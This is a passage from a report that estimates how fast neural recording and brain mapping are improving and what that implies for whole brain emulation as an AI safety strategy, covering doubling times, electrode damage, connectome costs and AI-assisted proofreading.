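| Speed | Individual spikes, timed to the millisecond | Usually 1 to 30 images a second, which misses many spikes |
| Depth | Wherever the probe can reach | Near the surface, except in transparent animals |
| Damage | Kills neurons along its path and causes scarring | Usually requires opening the skull and modifying neurons genetically |
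| Duration | Weeks to months, with gradual losses | Minutes to hours at a time |

A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage and can show single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that followed roughly 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish at over 200 images a second. Voltage imaging could eventually combine the speed of electrodes with the coverage of a microscope, but that experiment involved one fish, and recordings are still short.

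### The electrode record since the 1950s

For their 2011 estimate, Stevenson and Kording plotted how many neurons researchers had recorded simultaneously in 56 studies published over about five decades. Growth was close to exponential, with the number doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They predicted that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. In 2013, electrode arrays could record about 250, so reaching 1,000 required two more doublings.

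Musacchio judges that the trend Stevenson and Kording described largely held. Recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. Stevenson and Kording had listed several things that could stop the trend, including tissue damage and the difficulty of spike sorting.

Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* continues the list of studies, makes the data public and invites readers to send in missing results. It still describes the trend as a doubling about every seven years, but newer fits to the growing list give shorter doubling times.

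In 2021, the neuroscience blog xcorr reanalyzed the electrode data and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. Much of the difference came from the statistics. The usual method fits a line to the logarithm of the number of neurons and gives every study equal weight. The blog's model gave more weight to large recordings, most of which are recent, so it would produce a shorter doubling time if growth had sped up. A second model, which allowed the growth rate to rise, fit better and put the doubling time in 2021 at 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

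Mineault and colleagues used a language model to find more studies, added them to the earlier databases, and fitted only recordings made after 1990. This produced the estimate of 5.2 years cited earlier in the report, with an uncertainty of 0.2 years.

| Estimate for electrodes | Method | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | Constant growth since the 1950s | 7.4 years |
| Stevenson's later update | Extended data | 6 years |
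| xcorr, 2021 | Constant growth, more weight on large recordings | 4.5 years |
| xcorr, 2021 | Accelerating growth | 3.6 years in 2021 |
| Stevenson's 2021 refit | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | Constant growth since 1990 | 5.2 years |

Progress in electrode recording has probably sped up, since every later estimate of the doubling time is below 7.4 years. It is much less clear that progress is still accelerating. Of the ten largest electrode recordings that Mineault and colleagues found, nine used Neuropixels probes with several shanks. One successful design could therefore explain much of the recent improvement, and a similar jump might not happen again soon.

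Projections for 2045 depend heavily on whether they assume constant or accelerating growth. Under xcorr's accelerating model, an average recording would include a million neurons by then. Mineault and colleagues expect recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common in 2035, and at their doubling time that number would reach only about 38,000 by 2045.

Better probes can also raise the neuron count without reaching more of the brain. *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025) reports that Neuropixels Ultra, a version with smaller and more closely spaced recording sites, more than doubled the number of neurons detected in mouse visual cortex. At the trend rate, the count takes 5.2 years to double. But many of the extra neurons were already within range of older probes, which had failed to pick them out.

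### Record experiments and ordinary ones

Record neuron counts come from single teams working under favorable conditions, often with several probes, a particular animal and a short session. The Allen Institute runs standardized experiments on mice and describes datasets with hundreds of neurons recorded simultaneously, although its probes can measure more than 1,000 across many brain regions in a single experiment.

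Even studies that use the same kind of device report neuron counts differently. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies that each used a probe with 384 recording sites in human patients. One reported 202 neurons, as an example or a maximum, and the other reported an average of 54 per session. Someone who planned an experiment around the first number could easily record only about a quarter of the neurons they expected.

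The gap is larger for imaging. Light beads microscopy recorded about one million neurons in mouse cortex in 2021. If that record doubled every 1.6 years, the rate Mineault and colleagues estimate for imaging in general, it would pass 400 million by 2035, but they project only 10 million. Their projection is probably lower because a line fitted to many studies passes through the middle of them. Tracing that line back from 2035 gives about 23,000 neurons in 2021, far below the record at the time.

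The record has also fallen behind the trend. From one million neurons in 2021, it should have reached nearly six million by 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues still give about one million as the largest number for 2025. Four years is a short time and records often come in jumps, but the shortfall is a reason to doubt any projection that applies the average growth rate to the 2021 record.

### Extrapolating to whole brains

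If the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to get from a starting number of neurons to a target is

years = T × log₂(target / start)

where T is the doubling time. Going from 10,000 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion means multiplying by 8.6 million, which takes about 23 doublings. At 7.4 years each, that is roughly 170 years. The table applies the same formula to smaller targets. The starting point of 10,000 is generous, because the largest electrode recordings so far include several thousand neurons.

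| Doubling time | One million neurons | Mouse brain (70 million) | Human brain (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 49 years | 95 years | 170 years |
| 5.2 years | 35 years | 66 years | 120 years |
| 3.6 years | 24 years | 46 years | 83 years |

Some published dates for whole-brain recording are much too early. Sumner Norman, who co-wrote the summary of the January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment, started from 10,000 neurons and a doubling time of 7.4 years and concluded that electrodes could record the whole mouse brain by 2030 and the whole human brain by 2104. Norman rounded the two brains to 100 million and 100 billion neurons, which would put the dates at about 2121 and 2195. The mouse date is off by 91 years, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

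*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* also took imaging into account and gave a range for the mouse of two decades to a century after 2021.

Imaging seems to reach the whole human brain much earlier. The 2021 record of one million neurons is about 16.4 doublings short of the human brain's 86 billion. At 1.6 years per doubling, the trend would close that gap in 26 years, in about 2047. Starting instead from the projection of 10 million neurons in 2035 gives about 2056. The mouse brain is only six doublings beyond the 2021 record, so the same trend would reach it in about 2031.

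These dates are for recording every neuron, but a safety plan might need far fewer. Kaszás and colleagues point out that nobody knows what fraction of neurons is enough to map brain function fully. In many experiments, a few underlying patterns account for most of the activity related to an animal's behavior. However, recording more neurons may bring diminishing returns. When Stevenson and Kording used models to predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of others, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so going from 100 to 200 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If usefulness follows the same pattern, a constant doubling time produces steady rather than exponential gains.

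### Why the imaging trend may stop

Light scatters in brain tissue, and once it has scattered, a microscope has trouble telling which neuron it came from. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, give a typical scattering length of 25 to 200 micrometers for visible and near-infrared light. The fraction of light that travels a distance d without scattering is

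e^(−d/s)

where s is the scattering length. Even at 200 micrometers, the most favorable value, less than 1% of the light gets through one millimeter of tissue unscattered. After one centimeter, the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻²², or effectively nothing.

This has mattered little so far because the largest recordings come from the outer layers of the mouse brain. Mouse cortex has about 92,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, so a million neurons fill only about 11 cubic millimeters. The whole mouse brain is about 420 cubic millimeters, and the human brain is about 1.2 million. Researchers have increased the number of neurons they record by scanning faster and covering a wider area near the surface, but eventually there will be no more surface to cover. As with other S-curves, we can't tell from the early trend when this will happen.

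Larval zebrafish are transparent, so light scattering is much less of a problem when imaging their brains. In 2013, researchers imaged about 80,000 neurons, or 80% to 90% of the larval brain. A major 2025 dataset covers just over 70,000. With few neurons left to add, researchers have worked on speed and signal quality instead. Mineault and colleagues expect the same shift in other animals as imaging comes close to covering their whole brains.

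Small brains can also be hard to record for reasons other than their number of neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, but *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the best recordings capture only half of them, and less than a third when the worm can move freely. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can follow all the shapes its body makes.

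One possible way around scattering, suggested by Marblestone and colleagues, is to place tiny light detectors inside the brain, within a few scattering lengths of the neurons. Like electrodes, the detectors would take up space, give off heat and need a way to send out their data. Imaging might then improve at a rate closer to that of implants.

### How many neurons an electrode destroys

Inserting a probe kills some of the neurons a researcher wants to study. The butcher number is the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. Kaszás and colleagues estimated it for recent devices by multiplying the volume of tissue damaged during insertion by neuron density. In one human study, a Utah-style array with 96 electrodes recorded an average of 80 neurons and destroyed an estimated 23,040, a butcher number of 288.

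A simple calculation shows why this matters for scaling. If a device destroys B neurons for each one it records, then filling a brain with such devices could record at most

1 / (1 + B)

of the original neurons. A butcher number of 1 would mean losing half the brain to record the other half.

| Device | Butcher number | Largest possible share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Utah-style arrays in people | 188 to 290 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
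| Neuropixels | 4.6 to 8.7 | 10% to 18% |
| Carbon fibers | 1.6 to 4.3 | 19% to 39% |
| Best flexible probe | 1.5 | 40% |
| Target | Below 0.05 | Above 95% |

Norman had estimated butcher numbers of about 200 for the Utah array and 2.5 for Neuropixels, so the newer estimate for Neuropixels is two to three times worse. Devices have still improved greatly since the Utah array. One flexible probe recorded 1,355 neurons with a butcher number of 2.3, so a large recording need not be as destructive as the older human implants. But even the best device in the comparison is about 30 times above the target.

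The estimates leave out neurons that die later. The body treats a probe as a foreign object, and scar tissue can form around it. *Longitudinal multimodal assessment of neurodegeneration and vascular remodeling correlated with signal degradation* followed neurons near silicon electrodes for months. Half of those within 100 micrometers of the electrode tip had disappeared after an average of 137 days, a significantly greater loss than in animals with only a window in the skull. That distance includes nearly all the neurons an electrode can reliably record. Kaszás and colleagues are more optimistic about newer devices, whose thin shanks and better materials often prevent much of this damage. In mice, researchers using Neuropixels 2.0 have tracked over 80% of recorded neurons for up to two months.

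Thinner probes help, but they would have to be very thin to record every neuron in a piece of tissue. Kaszás and colleagues calculate what it would take to record all 92,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, assuming that shanks can take up no more than 1% of the tissue, a limit that Marblestone and colleagues had offered as a first guess. If each electrode can distinguish three neurons, as is typical today, researchers would need about 30,700 electrodes on 608 shanks, each less than 5 micrometers thick. If software could separate 100 neurons per electrode, close to the theoretical limit, 59 shanks of about 15 micrometers would be enough. Only seven current Neuropixels shanks would fit within the 1% limit.

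The gap between 608 shanks and 59 suggests that better spike sorting could replace a lot of hardware. Such software might improve faster than electrodes. But it cannot recover a signal that never reached an electrode, and in some experiments researchers could distinguish neurons only within about 30 micrometers of an electrode. Kaszás and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in the cortex will require a fundamentally new approach.

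### Heat and new methods

Recording devices also produce heat. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that equipment inside a mouse brain can give off about 40 milliwatts before the tissue warms by 2 °C, the most it can tolerate for hours without severe damage. They count 75 million neurons in the mouse brain, which leaves about half a billionth of a watt per neuron.

They also estimate how much data the equipment would have to handle. Checking each neuron 1,000 times a second and recording only whether it fired produces 75 billion bits a second, which they round up to 100 billion. The device could therefore use at most 0.4 trillionths of a joule per bit, including the energy to detect the spike and send the result out of the brain. Compression could greatly reduce the amount of data, because a neuron that fires five times a second on average is silent most of the time and produces only about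 45 bits of information a second, rather than 1,000. But distinguishing real spikes from noise usually takes far more than one bit per measurement.

These limits come from a simplified model of how blood cools the brain, and Marblestone and colleagues call them first approximations. They also looked for promising approaches, including a molecular recorder that would write each neuron's activity into a strand of DNA inside the cell for researchers to read later. It would need no wires or external light, but nobody had demonstrated it in neurons by 2013. If such a method worked, the electrode trend would be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

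### Data rates instead of neuron counts

Counting neurons alone overstates how well imaging performs, because a microscope measures each neuron much less often than an electrode does. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by how many times per second the method can measure each one. They cap this rate at 200, so electrodes that measure faster than that don't score any higher.

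Comparing recordings by measurements per second instead of by number of neurons narrows the gap between electrodes and microscopes. With each neuron capped at 200 measurements a second, an electrode recording of 3,000 neurons yields 600,000 measurements a second. A microscope that images one million neurons 10 times a second yields 10 million, about 17 times as many, though it records over 300 times as many neurons.

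By this measure, neural recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. Schons gives figures for a longer period. In the 1980s, researchers could measure about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. They can now measure one million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calls this a 1,000-fold increase over 40 years, but it is a 20,000-fold increase, so the doubling time is 2.8 years instead of 4. If the microscope takes only 10 images a second, the increase is 10,000-fold and the doubling time is 3 years.

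Projecting from data rates instead of neuron counts gives dates that are decades later. Measuring all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second requires 17.2 trillion measurements per second, which is 860,000 times the current 20 million, or nearly 20 doublings. At 2.6 to 2.8 years per doubling, recording would reach that rate around 2080, more than 30 years after the date projected from neuron counts. For the mouse, the date moves from about 2031 to about 2050.

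The earlier dates apply only to plans that can work from slow changes in brain activity, without the timing of individual spikes, and even then they are subject to the problem of scattering. Whole brain emulation may well require spike timing, since that timing affects how connections between neurons change.

### Recordings in people

Most of the large recordings come from mice and fish. Researchers can open a mouse's skull, modify its neurons genetically and kill it afterward to examine the tissue. In people, they can usually place electrodes only where a patient's treatment requires them, and they would have to modify the patient's neurons genetically to use calcium imaging.

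Human recordings are therefore much smaller. In the comparison by Kaszás and colleagues, a 2006 study with a 96-electrode Utah array recorded an average of 53 neurons. More recent studies recorded 80 neurons with 96 electrodes and 113 with 128. Such arrays can stay in place for long periods and have let paralyzed patients communicate through a computer.

Surgeons have also used Neuropixels during operations that patients already needed. Mass General describes recordings from three patients, one having surgery for epilepsy and two receiving deep brain stimulators. In two of them, the probe recorded more than 200 neurons for five to ten minutes. That is the largest count among the human studies here, but such a short recording could not support most of the uses described earlier, such as supplying feedback to an AI system during training.

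If the number of neurons recorded in people had doubled every 5.2 years since 2006, it would have grown from 53 to about 670 by 2025. The actual number is about 200 for recordings lasting a few minutes and about 100 for a long-term implant. This comparison is rough because it uses only a few studies, some of which reported averages and others their best results. But it suggests that recording in people has improved more slowly than the overall trend, which is a problem for any plan that needs human brain data.

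Commercial implants have more channels. Neuralink spreads its implant's electrodes over 64 flexible threads. The number of neurons recorded can differ from the number of channels, though. The human devices that Kaszás and colleagues compared detected between 0.14 and 1.28 neurons per recording site. At those rates, the 1,024 electrodes of Neuralink's monkey implant could record about 140 to 1,300 neurons. In 2023, Norman expected human implants to have hundreds to thousands of channels within five years, or tens of thousands in the best case.

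Starting from 200 neurons instead of 10,000 adds 5.6 doublings to every electrode projection in the table above. At 5.2 years per doubling, reaching a million recorded neurons in a person would take about 64 years instead of 35.

### Comparison with other technologies

Doubling times of 7.4 and 5.2 years are continuously compounded rates of 9.4% and 13.3% a year, the measure used in the patent study described earlier. These rates are ordinary for technologies in general, but electrode recording seems slow because people compare it with computing. Even the most optimistic estimate, a doubling every 3.6 years, is only about 19% a year, the average in that study.

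Calcium imaging's 1.6-year doubling time corresponds to 43% a year, faster than the study's estimate for integrated chips. The comparison is imperfect because the patent estimates cover whole fields, while the imaging figure is for a single measure that excludes speed and signal quality.

Imaging may have improved faster than electrodes partly because it can use more technology from large industries. xcorr attributes its fast progress to phone cameras and telecommunications, which have made good light sensors very cheap. A microscope that uses those sensors doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Electrodes also benefit from chip manufacturing, and the implant company Paradromics has adapted production methods from image sensors. But a better chip still needs a probe that can enter the brain without destroying too many neurons, and the phone industry has no reason to develop one.

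## Brain mapping and emulation: what AI speeds up and what it does not

Besides recordings of brain activity, an emulation needs a connectome, a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons. Researchers make connectomes from dead tissue, so they don't have to keep an animal alive, limit heat or catch individual spikes, as they do when recording brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental limit on mapping a mammal's brain like the one on recording its activity, because researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue. The main obstacles are cost and labor, and AI has recently reduced the largest part of both.

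### How to make a connectome

Researchers first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Each pixel has to represent a cube of tissue about 10 nanometers across to capture the finest parts of neurons. Imaging a mouse brain at that resolution produces about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data, and imaging a human brain produces at least 2,000 times as much.

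Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron through it. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges parts of different neurons by mistake. A single merge can assign many of one neuron's connections to another, so people check and correct the results by hand. Schons estimates that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches.

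Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. A light microscope cannot distinguish details less than about 200 nanometers apart, but if the tissue swells 20-fold in each direction, details 10 nanometers apart become distinguishable. Electron microscopes produce only grayscale images, whereas expansion microscopy also lets researchers stain chosen proteins in different colors, which helps them identify the kind of neuron.

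### The cost of each neuron

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans* and took 16 years of manual work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. That is a 165-fold fall in about 39 years, so the cost has halved every 5.3 years. Electrode recording has improved at almost the same pace. The connectome rate rests on estimates for two very different animals and may not apply to mammals.

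Mapping mammal brains costs far more. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. To map a whole mouse brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the total cost to about $14 per neuron. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron.

### Amdahl's law and the mouse brain

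In 2023 the British research charity Wellcome published a plan for a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and that proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion.

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025, reduces the need for human proofreading, the expensive part of brain mapping. It traces short segments of neurons, then looks for ways to join them. The system rejects a join if a neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, judges that the combined shape does not look like a real neuron. In a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method on axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's output. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports that proofreaders could check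 up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

An 80-fold saving on proofreading does not make the whole project 80 times cheaper. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for computing, gives the overall gain as

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original cost or time that the improvement affects and s is the factor by which it reduces that share. Even if s is enormous, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). The table applies the law to Wellcome's low and high estimates.

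| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 million | $300 million |
| Proofreading by earlier methods | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| Proofreading after an 80-fold cut | $88 million | $263 million |
| Total after the cut | $288 million | $563 million |
| Fall in total cost | 25-fold | 38-fold |
| Fall if proofreading were free | 36-fold | 71-fold |

After the cut, imaging makes up 53% to 70% of the total, so even much better proofreading software would save relatively little more.

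The real gain may be smaller, because these figures leave out the cost of aligning the images and tracing the neurons. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, puts that cost at $400 million a year for two years in Wellcome's plan. If it stayed the same, the total would fall only 7- to 16-fold. But much of that cost is for computing, so it may well fall too.

The baseline for the 84-fold figure is also uncertain. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* says that proofreading a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years, while Mineault and colleagues cite 300,000 to one million from the same plan. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that adding artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. The whole job would therefore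 take about 3,600 person-years. This is an 84-fold cut from 300,000 person-years, but only a 28-fold cut from 100,000. With a 28-fold cut in proofreading, the total cost in the table would fall 16- to 20-fold.

The time saved is smaller still. Wellcome expected the project to take up to 17 years, including about five for imaging. Even if proofreading were instant, imaging would still take about five years, so the project would finish at most about three times as fast unless it bought more microscopes.

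### What researchers have mapped so far

No one has mapped a whole mammal's brain. By late 2026, complete maps existed only for small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 300 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged several times, with proofreading under way in 2025 |
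| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, partly proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, with 104 neurons proofread in the original release |

AI has already reduced the work of mapping fly brains. Proofreading the female brain took 33 person-years, much of it by volunteers. For the male fly, *Autoproof* (2025) describes a model that finds 90% of the necessary joins with 20% of the effort. The same system proposed 200,000 joins for small fragments that no person had examined, and the team judged them accurate enough to accept automatically.

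Mouse tissue remains much harder. In the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, fully tracing about 1,500 neurons took years and over a million manual corrections. Januszewski and Rieger, who are developing PATHFINDER at Google, wrote in April 2026 that whole mammal brains remained "far out of reach" and that human checking was still the slowest step. Two months later, *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) also described proofreading as the field's bottleneck and released over 716,000 expert proofreading decisions for training AI to do more of it. The calculation in the table therefore shows what a mouse project could cost, but nobody has yet achieved those savings on a whole brain.

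A US National Institutes of Health program, with one center led by the Allen Institute, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons is more optimistic and sees a route to a complete mouse brain map in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, however, Schons estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars even if proofreading were almost fully automatic, which is closer to the table's $288–563 million.

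Mineault and colleagues scaled up Wellcome's costs by volume and estimated that mapping a human brain would cost $20–59 trillion. Schons's estimate of about $100 billion assumes automated proofreading and multiplies the mouse cost by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But imaging cost depends on volume, and a human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse brain. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone would cost $480–720 billion, so Schons's estimate also requires much cheaper imaging.

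### Making neurons easier to trace

PATHFINDER improves the tracing of neurons through grayscale images. E11 Bio instead marks each neuron so that software can recognize it. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses that each carry instructions for one of 18 proteins. When researchers inject a mixture of the viruses into a living mouse's brain, each neuron takes up a random selection and produces the corresponding proteins throughout the cell. The combination of proteins acts as a barcode, and 18 proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, different barcodes.

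Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, tested this on expanded tissue from the mouse hippocampus. About 80% of the cells they examined had a unique barcode. The barcodes helped software find the boundaries between neurons and rejoin broken pieces, so it could follow labeled neurons eight times as far before making an error. The software could also match pieces across a gap, which is useful because slices sometimes get lost or damaged and tracing cannot recover the missing tissue.

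The test covered 0.01 cubic millimeters, about one 50,000th of a mouse brain. Payne and colleagues estimate that they produced about 100,000 distinct barcodes, so in a whole mouse brain about 700 neurons would share each one. The software compares only pieces that are close together, which makes repeated barcodes less of a problem. Tracing eight times farther does not necessarily reduce labor eightfold, and nobody has shown that this improvement would multiply PATHFINDER's savings. Using the method in people would require injecting viruses into their brains while they are alive.

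### Scanning a human brain

Once AI handles most of the tracing, the time needed to map a human brain depends largely on the number of microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At $4 million each, a typical price for the fastest kind, they would cost $120 billion. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that $100 million worth of $250,000 microscopes could image a mouse brain in 3.75 years but would need about 9,000 years to image a human brain. Imaging the human brain in ten years would take 900 times as many of these microscopes, which would cost $90 billion.

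A 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk, written with help from an AI model, makes a much lower estimate. In one demonstration of expansion microscopy, a microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimeters of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes already collect images 56 times as fast, though not yet at the necessary resolution. If a microscope could reach that speed at the necessary resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

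Nobody has combined them yet, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that no one has tried expansion at anything near the scale of a human brain. Tissue can swell unevenly, and results can vary between batches. The memo also estimates that the world's factories make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. A one-year scan would need decades' worth of current production, though the microscopes are fairly simple and a determined buyer could have many more made.

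### The rules by which neurons change

Even a perfect map would show the brain at only one moment. According to the memo, scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds, but they know much less about how experience strengthens, weakens, adds or removes connections over hours and days. Without the rules for these changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form lasting memories, so it could hardly work on AI safety for months.

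Existing brain models are still missing a lot. In 2024 researchers at UC Berkeley used the fly's wiring diagram to simulate how its brain processes the taste of sugar. Schons reports that the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming. But the researchers had to silence most of the simulated brain, and the model could not learn.

Scientists cannot easily measure the missing rules, because the methods that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they cannot image the same synapse before and after it changes. They could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in known ways and examine different ones at different times. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation needs, or whether neurons in a dish change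 in the same way as neurons in a brain.

Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Eth argued that brains tolerate small errors, and some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. But according to the memo, drugs and lack of sleep, which alter the chemistry of learning, can change memory, mood and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong rules could resemble the original person after years on an unfamiliar drug. This weakens Eth's argument that an emulation of a decent person would start out with human values, because those values might not last.

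### How much time AGI would save

Suppose AGI arrived tomorrow and could do all the tracing, programming and experimental design almost instantly. The memo argues that human emulation would still take at least about a year, because several physical steps have to happen in order:

1. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can test how they change.
2. Researchers then have to build and check at least one mouse emulation, and possibly emulations of larger animals, before they risk a human brain.
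3. Fixing, swelling and staining the human brain takes several weeks, however many people or robots do it.
4. Imaging follows, and its length depends on how many microscopes are ready.

The memo's most optimistic estimate of the total time is about six months, which assumes that roughly $10 billion of equipment is available and that nearly everything works the first time. More than a year seems more likely. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who later find they failed to record an important protein cannot scan the same brain again. Repeating the mouse experiments a few times would add months.

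Schons also doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, and a failure in one can ruin those that follow. Many steps can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow. Skilled researchers rely on practical knowledge that takes years to learn and that nobody has fully written down. Equipment is expensive, and work on human brains needs ethical approval. New discoveries could also add work. For example, an accurate model of a neuron might turn out to need labels for hundreds of proteins instead of a few.

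In other sciences too, AI can speed up some stages of research and leave later ones, such as testing and checking, as the bottleneck. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as still expensive and slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to check the many ideas AI will generate as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

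Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* illustrates Amdahl's law with a project in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of the time. Doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. In one of the most ambitious forecasts, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). By Amdahl's law, that tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of the work, which would have to include most of the experiments.

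A good argument against this pessimism is that researchers can replace a slow step with a different one, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same. Expansion microscopy could remove the need for electron microscopes, and barcodes could remove much of the tracing. Blekhman describes a company, Capable, that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts is the AI that designs drugs. Blekhman takes this as evidence that physical work is the real bottleneck, but it also suggests that redesigning physical work can make it much faster.

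PATHFINDER is another reason for optimism. At the historical rate, an 80-fold fall in cost would take over 30 years, but PATHFINDER may have achieved it at once for the most labor-intensive step. Even the memo's estimate implies that AGI would shorten decades of work to about a year. Emulation would still come after AGI, too late for a plan that needs emulations to build AGI safely. It could help with a later deadline, such as the arrival of AI far more capable than people, if that came at least a year after AGI.

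### Whether an emulation would help if it arrived

Eth's plan needs emulations to do a lot of careful work before AI built from scratch becomes too powerful. The memo calculates that they would be too expensive and slow for that. It estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips (range 10,000 to 40,000). Memory is the main constraint, because the chips must hold the state of about 170 trillion synapses. Schons independently arrives at 20,000 chips for simulating a human brain, even with the simplest neuron model.

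At $2 an hour per chip, running an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It might think up to five times as fast as a person, so the equivalent of an hour of human thinking could cost as little as $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The memo argues that AGI would have to compete with human wages to transform the economy, so emulations would also be much more expensive than AGI.

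Speed is a bigger problem for Eth's argument, which uses Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people. The chips would have to synchronize 10,000 times for every second of simulated time. Even at 100 times human speed, they would have only one microsecond for each step, about as long as it takes to send a single message between chips. The largest simulation so far ran about 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, up to 120 times slower than real time.

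Better hardware could change these estimates a lot. The memo's central case needs about two petabytes of memory, or 25,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Some newer chips have 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 would be enough. Running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year, but a government could easily afford that, and it could be worth the price if a single trusted mind could do something that neither people nor AI could.

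It is harder to say what emulation would add to AI safety, because living people can already supervise AI and explain their values, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from what people have written. Emulation would offer exact copies of one person, but researchers would have to be confident that the copies were accurate and stayed that way. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances. A reader who replied to it agreed that emulation is unlikely to reduce the risk from AGI. Saad once thought that emulations might help with alignment but has become pessimistic, partly because they seem very unlikely to arrive in time.

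*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the opposite view of a finished emulation, arguing that it would be very helpful because it could make itself more intelligent and then prevent a catastrophe. But a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would probably give AI developers useful ideas without producing an emulation. Eth had the same worry about brain-inspired AGI.

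The memo estimates that harm by assuming that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day. More pessimistic assumptions give about four days. Both inputs are guesses, and the result would be far too low if AI progress stalled until someone found a missing idea in the brain.

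## Interpretability, formal proof and checks on computing

Interpretability, formal proof and checks on computing are safety-enabling technologies that don't involve living tissue, so they avoid obstacles such as scarring and the skull. In formal proof, a computer checks that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Checks on computing would show what people had used AI chips for. But nobody has kept a record of progress in these three technologies comparable to Stevenson and Kording's list of neural recordings, so it is hard to say how fast they improve.

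### Amodei's race between interpretability and AI

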